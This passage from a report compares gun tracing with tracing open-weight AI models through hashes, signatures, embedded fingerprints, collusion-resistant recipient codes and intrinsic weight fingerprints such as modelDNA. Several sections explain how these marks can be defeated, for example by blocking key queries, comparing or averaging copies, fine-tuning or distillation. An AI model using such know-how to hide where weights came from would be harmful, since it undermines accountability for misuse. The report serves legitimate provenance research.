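- Governments could make it a crime to possess or share blueprints intended for making weapons.
- Manufacturers could build software into 3D printers and milling machines that refuses to make gun parts.

The first two would help with factory-made guns. A homemade gun has no earlier legal holder to find, and under the UN's definitions its point of diversion is the moment somebody made it. Since technology will keep changing, Nicolin and colleagues suggest that governments consider keeping the group, or replacing it with something similar, after 2028.

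### What happened when traces exposed a gun shop

Traces succeed most often within a single country with good commercial records. In the United States, police send a gun's details to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Federal law forbids a central register of gun owners, so the ATF contacts the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the shop, where somebody looks up the form the first buyer signed. In its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*, the ATF reports that it identified a buyer for about three quarters of the crime guns it traced from 2017 to 2021.

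This rate is not comparable with the UN's 28 per cent because the UN's indicator requires a trace to identify the point of diversion. The ATF counts a trace as complete when it reaches the first retail buyer, who may have lawfully sold the gun years before it was stolen from someone else. Many traces to the same shop, especially of guns sold only months earlier, can still reveal a problem even if no single trace does. The ATF found that about 1 per cent of active dealers accounted for more than half of the traces to active dealers in 1998. Some had many traces because they sold a lot of guns, but others were careless or dishonest.

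Badger Outdoors, a gun shop just outside Milwaukee, had sold more than half of the guns that the city's police recovered from criminals soon after sale. In 1999, press reports based on trace data identified it as the country's leading seller of crime guns. In May of that year, although no court or new law required it to, the shop stopped selling the small, cheap handguns known as "Saturday night specials".

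Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, studied the results with Jon Vernick and Maria Bulzacchelli in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals* (2006). They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether the numbers depart from it afterwards. Recently sold cheap handguns among the city's crime guns fell by 96 per cent. Recently sold crime guns of all kinds from this shop fell by 73 per cent, and new crime guns from all shops fell by 44 per cent.

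The last figure matters most, because criminals might have switched to other dealers. If Badger had supplied 55 per cent of new crime guns, a 73 per cent fall in the number it supplied would have reduced the total by 40 per cent. The total fell by slightly more, so other dealers do not seem to have replaced the guns Badger stopped supplying.

In 2003 Congress restricted the release of trace data through the Tiahrt Amendment. *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns to Criminals in Milwaukee* (2012), by the same three researchers and Katherine Vittes, reports that after the amendment the number of guns passing from the same shop to criminals within a year of sale rose by 203 per cent.

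The two studies are stronger evidence together than alone, because the number of crime guns from the shop fell after public exposure and rose after Congress reduced that exposure. But both concern the same shop in one city. Congress gave dealers other protections at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the secrecy of the data. The researchers also did not show that fewer new guns led to fewer shootings, and criminals could still use the many older guns in circulation.

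In another study, Webster's group similarly found that the supply of new guns to criminals in Chicago fell by nearly half after undercover police caught dealers making illegal sales and the city sued them. The researchers saw a possible effect in Detroit, where officials took similar action, and none in Gary, Indiana.

In all these cases, the guns stopped flowing because somebody put pressure on their suppliers. Tracing identifies those suppliers so that the public, a court or a licensing authority can press them. In Milwaukee, publicity was enough at first. In 2015, a jury ordered the shop's successor, Badger Guns, to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers shot with a gun it had sold to a stand-in buyer. In the Liberian case, Belgrade revoked the arms broker's licences. Conflict Armament Research says that several companies responded to its traces by restricting exports or taking steps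 against misuse of their products.

Pressure works much less well on an army that lost rifles in an ambush, and not at all on a factory that has closed. Tracing AI models could reduce misuse through pressure only if it identified someone who could have acted differently and whom others could influence.

### Maryland's database of cartridge cases

Maryland tried to trace guns without relying on serial numbers. When a gun fires, its metal parts press tiny marks into the cartridge case, which a semi-automatic pistol then ejects. A law passed in 2000 required manufacturers to supply a test-fired case with every new handgun sold in the state. Police planned to scan these cases and compare them with cases found at crime scenes. A match would identify the gun, and the sales record would identify its buyer, even if the shooter had taken the gun away or removed its serial number.

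Maryland collected more than 300,000 cartridge cases and spent about $5 million. *The Baltimore Sun* reported in *Maryland scraps gun "fingerprint" database after 15 failed years* (2015) that the system had not solved a single crime. Police stopped scanning the cartridge cases in 2007, but manufacturers had to keep sending them until the state ended the requirement in October 2015.

The idea has a sound basis, since examiners can often tell whether two cartridge cases came from the same gun by comparing them under a microscope. But finding the right case among hundreds of thousands is difficult because pistols of the same model leave similar marks, one pistol leaves different marks on different brands of ammunition, and its parts change with wear. The collection also covered only new handguns sold in Maryland, so it could not help with older guns or those from other states.

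*The reference ballistic imaging database revisited* (2015), by Jan De Ceuster and Sylvain Dujardin, tested computer matching on cartridge cases from 600 pistols of the same model. An older system had put the correct match first in only 19 per cent of searches. A newer one did so in 38 per cent, but ranked 36 per cent of the potential matches below thirtieth. To find 90 per cent of the matches, an examiner would have had to compare at least 43 per cent of the database on screen. In Maryland's collection, the same proportion would be about 130,000 cartridge cases per search.

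The US National Research Council had already advised against a national database of this kind in *Ballistic Imaging* (2008). It saw more promise in comparing cartridge cases from different crime scenes, a smaller collection in which every case comes from a gun used in a crime. Researchers who hope to recognise AI models by their intrinsic fingerprints face a similar problem, because a method that can tell ten models apart may still give too many false matches in a repository of millions.

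## What could serve as a serial number for model weights?

A serial number identifies one gun, but every download of an open-weight model is the same file. A mark in that file can show an investigator which model someone is running, but not who downloaded it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) defines a model watermark as a property that identifies either a model or a single instance of one. Most available methods cannot identify a single instance.

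| Candidate | What it identifies | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | One exact file | Any change to the file |
| Digital signature | The publisher of an exact set of files | Any change to the files, or deleting the signature |
| Embedded mark that all copies share | A model and, if the mark survives, its derivatives | Enough further training, merging or pruning; distillation; blocking the questions that reveal the mark |
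| Recipient mark | The party who received a particular copy | The same changes, and recipients who pool their copies |

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents of a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 256 bits long whether the file holds a photograph or a 140-gigabyte model. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A hosting site that has a model's hash can therefore find exact copies of the model, even if someone has renamed them.

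A hash can't be removed from a weights file the way a serial number can be removed from a gun, because anyone with the file can recalculate it. But changing a single weight by a tiny amount produces a completely different hash, while the model works as before. Fine-tuning, quantization and merging also change the hash, as does saving the same weights in another file format. A list of hashes would catch people who upload a withdrawn model unchanged but miss anyone who first made even a trivial change.

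### Signed releases

A digital signature can show who published a file, which a hash cannot. The developer uses a private key, which stays secret, to calculate a signature for a particular set of files. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed those files and that nobody has changed them since.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A model usually comes as many files, including the weights and various settings. The signing program calculates a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the developer does not have to alter or repackage the model. A user's program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed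 list, and the check fails if any file is different.

The user also needs to know whose key made the signature. A company can show this with a certificate or by signing through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check that the signature belongs to a particular IBM e-mail address.

Several large companies have adopted the standard. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. IBM signs all versions of Granite 4.0 that it publishes on Hugging Face, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the standard's developers have built it into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Google (2025) recommends checking a signature when somebody uploads a model to a hosting site, when a company chooses it for an application, and when a developer trains it further.

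Signatures are good at exposing counterfeits. If a stranger uploads a doctored model under NVIDIA's name, users who check the signature will notice. But signatures are of little use against someone who wants to hide where a model came from, because that person can change the weights, delete the signature file and publish the result under a new name. As long as most models are unsigned, a missing signature will not look suspicious.

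In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Sharif points out that Sigstore is also limited to stored model files and does not cover the answers a model produces. Someone who only uses a model through a website never receives the files, so they have nothing to check.

### Marks trained into a model

An embedded mark is part of the model, so it may survive changes that would invalidate a signature. Casper and colleagues describe two main types. One adds a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which an investigator needs access to the weights to find. The other teaches the model an unusual behaviour, which an investigator can look for by asking the model questions, even through a website.

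*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of the second type. The developer writes a secret list of questions, called keys, pairs each with an unusual answer, and fine-tunes the model until it gives those answers. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it the secret questions and counts the matching answers.

The pairs are hard to choose. A model can learn keys made of random gibberish with little effect on anything else, but whoever runs the model can easily spot and block them. Keys that look like ordinary questions are harder to block, but training a model to give random answers to them damages it. With earlier methods, the model's performance fell significantly after 256 marks.

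Nasery and colleagues choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. They rank the tokens by probability, skip the top ones that together account for about 80 per cent of it, and pick one of the next three at random. On average, the unmarked model would have given the chosen answer 1.4 per cent of the time. During training, they keep pulling the weights back towards their original values and mix in ordinary text written by the original model.

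Researchers used this method to put 24,576 marks into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, without a significant drop in its benchmark scores.

A developer needs many marks partly because an unmarked model will sometimes give the right answer by chance. Since the method picks each answer at random from three candidates, any other model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching it, provided the random choices stay secret. If the developer tests *M* keys and claims the model when more than *m* answers match, the chance of a false claim is at most

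exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²),

where *k* is the number of candidates, here three. With 100 keys and a threshold of 60 matches, this is less than one in a million.

The other reason is that every test reveals the keys. The company running a suspect model can see which questions the developer asked, block them and tell others. In the worst case each key works only once, so at 100 keys per test, 24,576 marks would last for 245 tests.

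Nasery and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. About 77 per cent of the marks survived in a model with 1,024, and more than 60 per cent in a model with 8,192, which leaves about 4,900, plenty for a test. Dropping the measures that protect the model's general performance would have kept 97 per cent of the 1,024 marks but lowered its benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0. In this test they fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way and did not try to remove the marks.

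Older embedded marks have done worse on derivative models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) tested several methods on 48 such models. Two kinds of embedded mark succeeded in 52 and 58 per cent of cases, while three intrinsic fingerprints, which use patterns already present in a model, succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the intrinsic fingerprints, one of which is Xu and Sheng's own. Those methods could use the weights and only had to identify the right family out of six, whereas an embedded mark succeeded only if the model produced a secret answer. Xu and Sheng did not test the newer method of Nasery and colleagues.

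A developer can also read a mark without a secret question and answer. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a method in which the developer trains the model to memorise certain data and later looks for signs of memorisation in the probabilities it assigns to tokens. The model gives no odd answer that someone might notice, but the developer needs to see those probabilities, which a website that shows only the finished text does not provide. In tests, the mark could still be detected after merging and after pruning, which removes less important weights. Nobody had yet tested it against an attack designed to erase the memorised data.

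Casper and colleagues report that embedded marks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after the model is quantized, fine-tuned, merged or pruned. They also report that no standard test covers realistic sequences of changes, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning. Even some of the more robust marks in the weights are vulnerable to distillation.

They also found no mention of any technique for establishing provenance in the technical reports for the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. The developers may still have used one, since a developer who relies on secret questions has a reason not to mention them.

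A developer might also claim someone else's model by finding questions that it already answers in a distinctive way. Russinovich and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, guard against this by using a cryptographic hash to assign an answer to each question. A false claimant would then have to find questions whose assigned answers match the model's existing answers, which is not feasible for a large enough set of questions.

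### A different mark for each recipient

None of these marks distinguishes one copy from another. A developer who gives a model to a limited number of known recipients can tell the copies apart by training a different set of marks into each. Amiri, in a thesis on the same problem with confidential documents, calls such a mark a hidden serial number. If a copy leaks, the developer reads the mark and looks up who received that copy.

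The mark can be short if each recipient acts alone. Fourteen bits give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different numbers, enough for 10,000 recipients. The developer could write 14 secret questions and choose two unusual answers to each, one for 0 and the other for 1. A few spare questions would be wise, since fine-tuning may erase some of the answers.

This fails when recipients compare their copies. Suppose, in a smaller scheme, one recipient has the number 0011 and another has 0101. Their copies differ in the second and third positions, so they can find those two marks and set each one as they like. They might release a copy marked 0111 or 0001, which would point to an innocent person.

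Boneh and Shaw studied this problem in the 1990s, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, with software, documents, music and video in mind. Their solution depends on what is now called the marking assumption, that colluders can find and change a mark only where their copies differ. They cannot see a mark that all their copies share, so it passes unchanged into the copy they release.

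Their basic code for three recipients uses two blocks of marks:

| Recipient | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A | all 1s | all 1s |
| B | all 0s | all 1s |
| C | all 0s | all 0s |

The developer shuffles the positions so that recipients don't know which marks belong to which block. If A and C collude, they find that A has a 1 at every position and C has a 0. They can't tell the blocks apart, so whatever they do, each block should end up with about the same share of 1s. If the leaked copy has many more 1s in the second block than in the first, B must have taken part, because only B's marks differ between the blocks.

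The same idea works for any number of recipients, but the number of marks grows with the cube of the number of recipients. Boneh and Shaw found a shorter code for when the developer can assume a limit on the number of colluders. The number of marks in this code grows with the fourth power of that limit.

### How many marks are enough?

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the fourth power to a square by assigning the marks at random. For each position, the developer picks a secret probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1. Each recipient gets a 1 at that position with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise.

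When a copy leaks, the developer looks at every position where the leaked copy has a 1. A recipient whose own copy also has a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and a recipient whose copy has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points. If *p* is 0.1, for example, a recipient gains 3 points for the rare 1 and loses a third of a point for the common 0. An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel on average. The colluders' scores rise because the marks in the leaked copy came from their copies. The developer accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

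Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, give the length of the code as

*m* = 100 × *c*² × ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉,

where *c* is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, *ε* is the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 10 colluders and a chance of one in a million, the natural logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14. The code therefore needs 100 × 10² × 14 = 140,000 marks, 10,000 times as many as without collusion. (It is a coincidence that 14 is also the number of bits in the simple scheme.)

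The threshold in this example is 2,800 points. An innocent recipient's score averages zero, with a standard deviation of at most about 374, so the threshold is more than seven standard deviations above the average. However the ten colluders choose their marks, their scores add up to at least 35,000 on average, or 3,500 each. At least one of them is therefore very likely to pass 2,800, but the code is not guaranteed to identify the other nine.

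Each innocent recipient has a one-in-a-million risk of being accused. With 10,000 recipients, the chance that the developer accuses anyone innocent could be as high as 1 per cent. Reducing that overall risk to one in a million would take 240,000 marks.

Later work shortened the code considerably, mostly through better proofs and better scoring. Blayer and Tassa replaced the constants that Tardos had chosen fairly arbitrarily, and their simulations suggested that much shorter codes would usually work in practice. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) used a rule that also scores the positions where the leaked copy has a 0, which Tardos had ignored. *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2014) gives the theoretical minimum code length for large groups of colluders.

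| Version of the code | Constant in place of 100 | Marks needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos, original proof | 100 | 140,000 |
| Blayer and Tassa, improved proof | 85 | 119,000 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, any number of colluders | 23.79 | about 33,000 |
| Blayer and Tassa, simulations | below 8 | below 11,200 |
| Laarhoven, minimum for large groups | 2 | about 2,800 |

The last figure is only a rough guide here, because ten colluders are not a large group in the mathematical sense. Laarhoven and de Weger's constant also falls as the group grows, to about 4.93 for very large groups.

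A developer can reduce the number of marks further by accepting a higher risk of missing the colluders altogether. Blayer and Tassa think this is sensible, because accusing an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one escape once, and people who leak copies tend to do it again. An AI developer might disagree, since a single leak could make a dangerous model available to everyone.

In all these versions, the number of marks grows with the square of the number of colluders, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the marks.

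### Can a model hold that many?

Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 question-and-answer pairs into an 8-billion-weight model, fewer than the 33,000 needed. But if a missing pair counts as a 0, each copy needs only the pairs that stand for 1s. That is about half of the total, or 16,500 pairs in an average copy, which should fit. The original code would need about 70,000 pairs per copy, far more than anyone has shown a model of this size can hold.

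Fine-tuning is a bigger problem than the limit on capacity. Under the marking assumption, colluders cannot change marks they don't know about, but fine-tuning can erase marks without anyone finding them first. The developer would need extra marks to make up for these losses, which the proofs behind the figures in the table do not account for.

Nasery and colleagues tested a simpler code of their own. They simulated 2,048 copies of a model, and each mark had a 24.3 per cent chance of appearing in any given copy. Three colluders then compared their copies' answers to each question. When the answers differed, they could give the majority answer, give the minority answer or refuse to reply. With more than 2,048 different marks in total, or about 500 per copy, the developer almost always identified at least one of the three.

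Refusing doesn't protect the colluders, because their copies agree on the marks that all three share, which should be about 29 of the 2,048. Each colluder has all 29, whereas an innocent recipient has about seven of them on average.

The number of marks that Nasery and colleagues prove sufficient grows extremely fast with the number of colluders. They expect groups to stay small, because ten colluders who run all ten of their copies for every answer pay ten times as much for computing. That argument does not apply to colluders who average their copies into one model, which costs no more to run than a single copy. Nasery and colleagues also leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work.

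Russinovich and Salem have a different design, in which every pair of copies shares at least two marks. It needs at least *N*(*N* − 1) marks for *N* copies, which is a manageable 9,900 for 100 recipients but almost 100 million for 10,000. Each copy holds only a small part of the total, though with 10,000 recipients that would still be about 20,000 marks.

*BlackCATT* (2026) studies colluders who combine the weights themselves in federated learning, where several participants train a model together and each has a copy. Putting different marks into the copies by ordinary methods was not enough to identify colluders who averaged their weights. A method that simulates such averaging while it trains the marks did much better. It also mostly withstood colluders who took each layer of the network from a randomly chosen copy. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) describes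 a similar attack, taking each mark from a random member of the group, as the colluders' best strategy against Tardos-type codes.

*BlackCATT* mentions two ways participants could get around its method. They could try to remove the marks by training the combined model further on their own data, or they could leak a copy from an earlier stage of training, which performs less well but has weaker marks.

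### Leaks, licences and open publication

Recipient marks make most sense where a developer knows who has the weights and has told those recipients not to share them. For example, a company might license its model to 50 hosting firms, or a developer might stage a release by first giving the weights to a small group of testers and publishing them only if nothing alarming turns up. The UK AI Security Institute recommends both staged release and identity checks on customers. A recipient mark would need those checks to lead to a real person or company. With a few dozen recipients, the developer could use enough marks to deal with small groups of colluders.

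The mark would still only show whose copy leaked. A hacker might have stolen it from a careless tester, much as thieves steal rifles from an army depot, and the developer would need other evidence to establish that. Weights stolen from the developer's own servers may have no recipient mark. To check for a mark, the developer also has to obtain the leaked weights or be able to query the model, which is impossible if the thief runs it in private.

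None of this works when weights are published openly, because everyone downloads the same file. A hosting site could in theory require people to register and give each a slightly different version. But one person could register a hundred times under false names and would then count as a hundred colluders. A code that withstands a hundred colluders instead of ten needs up to a hundred times as many marks. Users could also no longer check their download against a single published hash, and the developer would have to sign every version separately.

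Even a perfect code would not solve the main problem, which is that people who download an open model are usually free to share it. The first person to register could lawfully post their copy elsewhere, and thousands of others could download it without registering. If one of them later misused the model, the code would lead investigators to the person who had posted it.

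## How can investigators tell that one model descends from another?

An investigator who has the weights of two models can often tell whether one descends from the other, even if neither contains an embedded mark. Fine-tuning, quantization and merging all start from existing weights and leave most of them close to their original values. Researchers call the surviving patterns intrinsic fingerprints. These fingerprints identify a model's family more reliably than its exact parent, and they cannot reveal distillation.

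### Why ancestry stays measurable

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts by setting its weights to random numbers. Training changes them a great deal, but traces of the random start remain. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), these traces persist even when a developer trains the model further on quite different text.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) offers an explanation of why weights can reveal a model's ancestry. Many different sets of weights would make a model behave identically. Training pushes the weights only in directions that change the model's answers, so it tends not to move them from one of these equivalent sets to another. The random initial weights largely determine which set the model ends up with, and its descendants inherit that set.

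The argument is exact only under idealised conditions, but an experiment supports it. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two collections of text. Models matched if they had the same starting weights and did not match if they had different ones, regardless of which text they had learned from.

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than the original training did. The simplest way to measure the change is cosine similarity, which compares two lists of weights, *a* and *b*, position by position:

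cosine = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose three weights in a model are 0.20, −0.50 and 0.10, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.21, −0.49 and 0.10. Their cosine similarity is 0.9997. With only three weights, an unrelated model could also score quite high by chance. With billions of weights, chance agreements and disagreements cancel out, so unrelated models score close to zero.

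Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with six of its derivatives:

| Derivative model | Further training, in tokens | Cosine with Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9980 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9986 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9996 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.9276 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.5333 |
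| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.5081 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, with up to a few billion tokens, hardly lowers the similarity score between a model and its descendant. Even after 700 billion tokens, the score is about 15 times the average for unrelated models, which was 0.034 in the same study.

### What investigators compare

Cosine similarity rarely matches unrelated models. When Tang and colleagues counted any score of 0.5 or more as a match, it found 92 per cent of the related pairs in their main test and matched none of 588 unrelated pairs. But it only works if the two models have the same shape. Smaller models that researchers had cut out of Llama-2-7B scored between 0.02 and 0.03 against it, no higher than unrelated models.

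Investigators can use other signals to compare models of different sizes. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. This part contains four matrices, or tables of weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves, one for each type of matrix.

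Yoon and colleagues then calculate the correlation between the curves of two models. It is 1 if the curves have the same shape, even if one model's weights are all twice as large. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to fit. The method is quick and still works after a lot of further training, but it reduces billions of weights to one number per matrix per layer. Two unrelated curves that both happen to rise towards the last layer will correlate strongly.

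Researchers also use a matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly one matrix in each layer spreads this stretch over its directions. The results are averaged within each of eight groups of layers, so the fingerprint of a whole model is eight numbers. In the paper's main test, ordinary relatives scored at least 0.97, quantized and pruned copies at least 0.91, and 14 unrelated pairs at most 0.23.

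*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares more than 110 pairs of models by the sizes of their singular values and by the directions that go with them. Comparing sizes separated different families well but gave a model and all its derivatives scores close to 1. Comparing directions showed how far a derivative had moved from the original. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on a tenth of a public dataset, 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it, and 0.814 against Meta's own chat version.

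The size measure in that study is less novel than it looks, because it is almost the same quantity as the spread that Yoon and colleagues measure. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, which always equals the sum of its squared weights, and weights usually average about zero. The main difference seems to be that Chen and colleagues also include the feed-forward matrices, which make up most of the rest of each layer.

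The last signal is internal activity. Investigators feed the same sentences into two models and compare the numbers that pass between their layers. This works even when the models have different shapes, but unrelated models also have similar activity. Tang and colleagues found that the usual similarity formula can give 0.976 for two sets of random numbers with only 200 test sentences. A corrected formula gave 0.001 for the same numbers, but seven well-known models with no common ancestry still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other.

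When Tang and colleagues replaced these models' weights with random numbers, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Much of the similarity therefore comes from training, probably because developers train their models on similar text for similar purposes. REEF, a well-known method, treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. On this test, it wrongly matched every unrelated pair. *FNF* (2026) reports scores as high as 0.91 between clearly unrelated models.

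Models trained on the same data can look more alike than a fine-tuned model and its parent. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared the tokens that models favour just before their final layers. Models trained on identical data but sharing no weights had an average similarity score of 0.48, while fine-tuned models and their parents averaged 0.39. There were only three pairs of each kind, and a correction for shared vocabulary almost removed the difference, but the result shows why similar activity is weak evidence of descent. Tang and colleagues instead measured how the activity changes from one layer to the next, and their method made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs.

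### From a score to a probability

A similarity score does not show how likely it is that two unrelated models would match by chance. Zhang and Goldstein calculate this directly. They use the embeddings, a table in which each token has its own row of numbers, and look for the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's. For unrelated models the best rotation should be random. They measure how far it departs from randomness with a score *c*, and the chance of reaching that score by luck is roughly at most

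*n*! × exp(−*c*²/2),

where *n* is the number of columns in the table and *n*! allows for the many ways of matching the columns. A small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba has 896 columns, so *c* must exceed about 102 before the formula gives a probability below 1. Zhang and Goldstein trained this model on another 12 billion tokens with a new vocabulary and compared the result with the original. The score was 325.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

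Such a number practically rules out coincidence if the assumption of randomness is right. It doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Two models trained separately from the same random starting weights would also match.

Zhang and Goldstein compared their method with earlier ones on LeaFBench, a public benchmark. With thresholds set to allow 1 per cent false matches, their method found all the related pairs, the attention-spread method of Yoon and colleagues found 99.2 per cent, and REEF found 63.4 per cent.

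### modelDNA

Most of these methods exist as research code, which few people outside the field could run. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that combines several of them and checks a model against a database of 37 base models. The tool runs on an ordinary laptop and takes about two minutes per model.

modelDNA is fast because it doesn't download the whole model. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, of which modelDNA reads 100 to 300 megabytes, or 2 per cent at most. An index at the start of each file shows where every matrix begins. From each matrix the tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights, or 524,288 weights in all. It chooses the blocks pseudo-randomly, based only on the matrix's function, layer and size, so it samples two models of the same design at the same positions.

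A sample of this size is more than enough, because if two matrices contained unrelated random numbers, the cosine of the samples would fall within about 0.003 of zero 19 times out of 20. In one test, Bin Adil and Aamir read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte, 4-bit quantized copy of the model Mistral-7B. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

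The tool also compares the attention spread, the singular values and some short lists of weights that rescale the numbers between layers. A formula combines all the signals into a probability of descent. At 0.90 or above, the tool reports a match, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If it cannot calculate a signal, it uses the average for unrelated models, so that missing evidence does not count as a sign of descent.

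Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 13 models whose publishers had documented their parents, with eight candidate parents for each. It ranked the right parent first for all 13 and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66.

This is a very small benchmark, as its creators acknowledge. A tool that makes no errors in 107 comparisons could still have a false-match rate of almost 3 per cent, and one that finds 13 parents out of 13 could still miss about 20 per cent. (These are the upper limits at 95 per cent confidence. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same models appear in many of the comparisons.)

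Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. If modelDNA wrongly matched one model in a thousand, a scan of the whole site would produce about 2,900 false matches, but a test with 107 comparisons would probably not show any.

The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Bin Adil and Aamir did not count comparisons with the wrong parent from the right family, since those models are related. They scored two difficult derivatives separately. modelDNA found no match for the first, SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had enlarged Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. The second was a quantized copy in a format that the tool cannot fully read. modelDNA ranked the right parent first for this copy but did not report a match.

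### Reading the recipe of a merge

A merged model has more than one parent, and modelDNA can sometimes work out how much each of them contributed. Suppose someone merges models A and B by taking 70 per cent of each weight from A and 30 per cent from B:

| Position | Model A | Model B | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

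At every position the merged weight lies 30 per cent of the way from A to B. Real merges are less tidy, so the tool uses least squares, which finds the proportions that make the total squared error as small as possible. If *a*, *b* and *y* are the sampled weights of A, B and the merged model, the share of B is

Σ(*y* − *a*)(*b* − *a*) / Σ(*b* − *a*)².

Most merged models combine fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so the parents' weights are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more. Estimating each parent's share from the raw weights would be very unstable, because almost any mixture of the parents would fit. The calculation therefore uses the differences between the parents. Requiring the shares to add up to 100 per cent removes the part the parents have in common and leaves what each learned in fine-tuning.

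Bin Adil and Aamir tested whether a tool could recover each parent's share of a merged model, using merges whose makers had published the shares. For Monarch-7B, which has three parents, the published shares were 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and the tool estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose maker had varied the mixture from layer to layer, the estimated shares for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones.

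The tool has more trouble establishing that a model is a merge. Adding a second candidate parent always improves the fit a little, even if that candidate is unrelated to the model, so modelDNA reports a merge only if the improvement is large. It labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous" despite getting each parent's share right, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

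An investigator also has to put the right models on the list of possible ancestors. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and the tool attributed it entirely to Monarch-7B when that model was on the list. When the list contained only earlier ancestors, the tool gave one of them a 44 per cent share, which reflected distant ancestry and not a recipe that anyone had used.

### Cisco's definition of provenance

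Investigators need to agree on what descent means before they can say whether one model descends from another. Cisco, the networking company, has published a definition called the Model Provenance Constitution, under which two models share provenance if a chain of derivation connects their trained weights. Each step in the chain can be further training, distillation, an exact copy, or a mechanical change such as quantization or merging.

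Two models may have the same design, training data or vocabulary and still be independent. Two sizes of model from the same series may also be independent if the developer trained each from scratch. The same applies to two models trained separately from the same random initial weights, but comparing weights may not be enough to show that these models are independent, because Zhang and Goldstein's method classifies them as related.

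Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence: documentation from the publisher that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the files, and authoritative third-party analysis. If the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco treats the models as independent.

Cisco has released a free toolkit that compares two models or checks one against about 150 base models. It combines five signals from the weights, including cosine similarity and the geometry of the embeddings, and classified 107 of 111 test pairs correctly. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers, or rebuilding the whole vocabulary for a specialised field.

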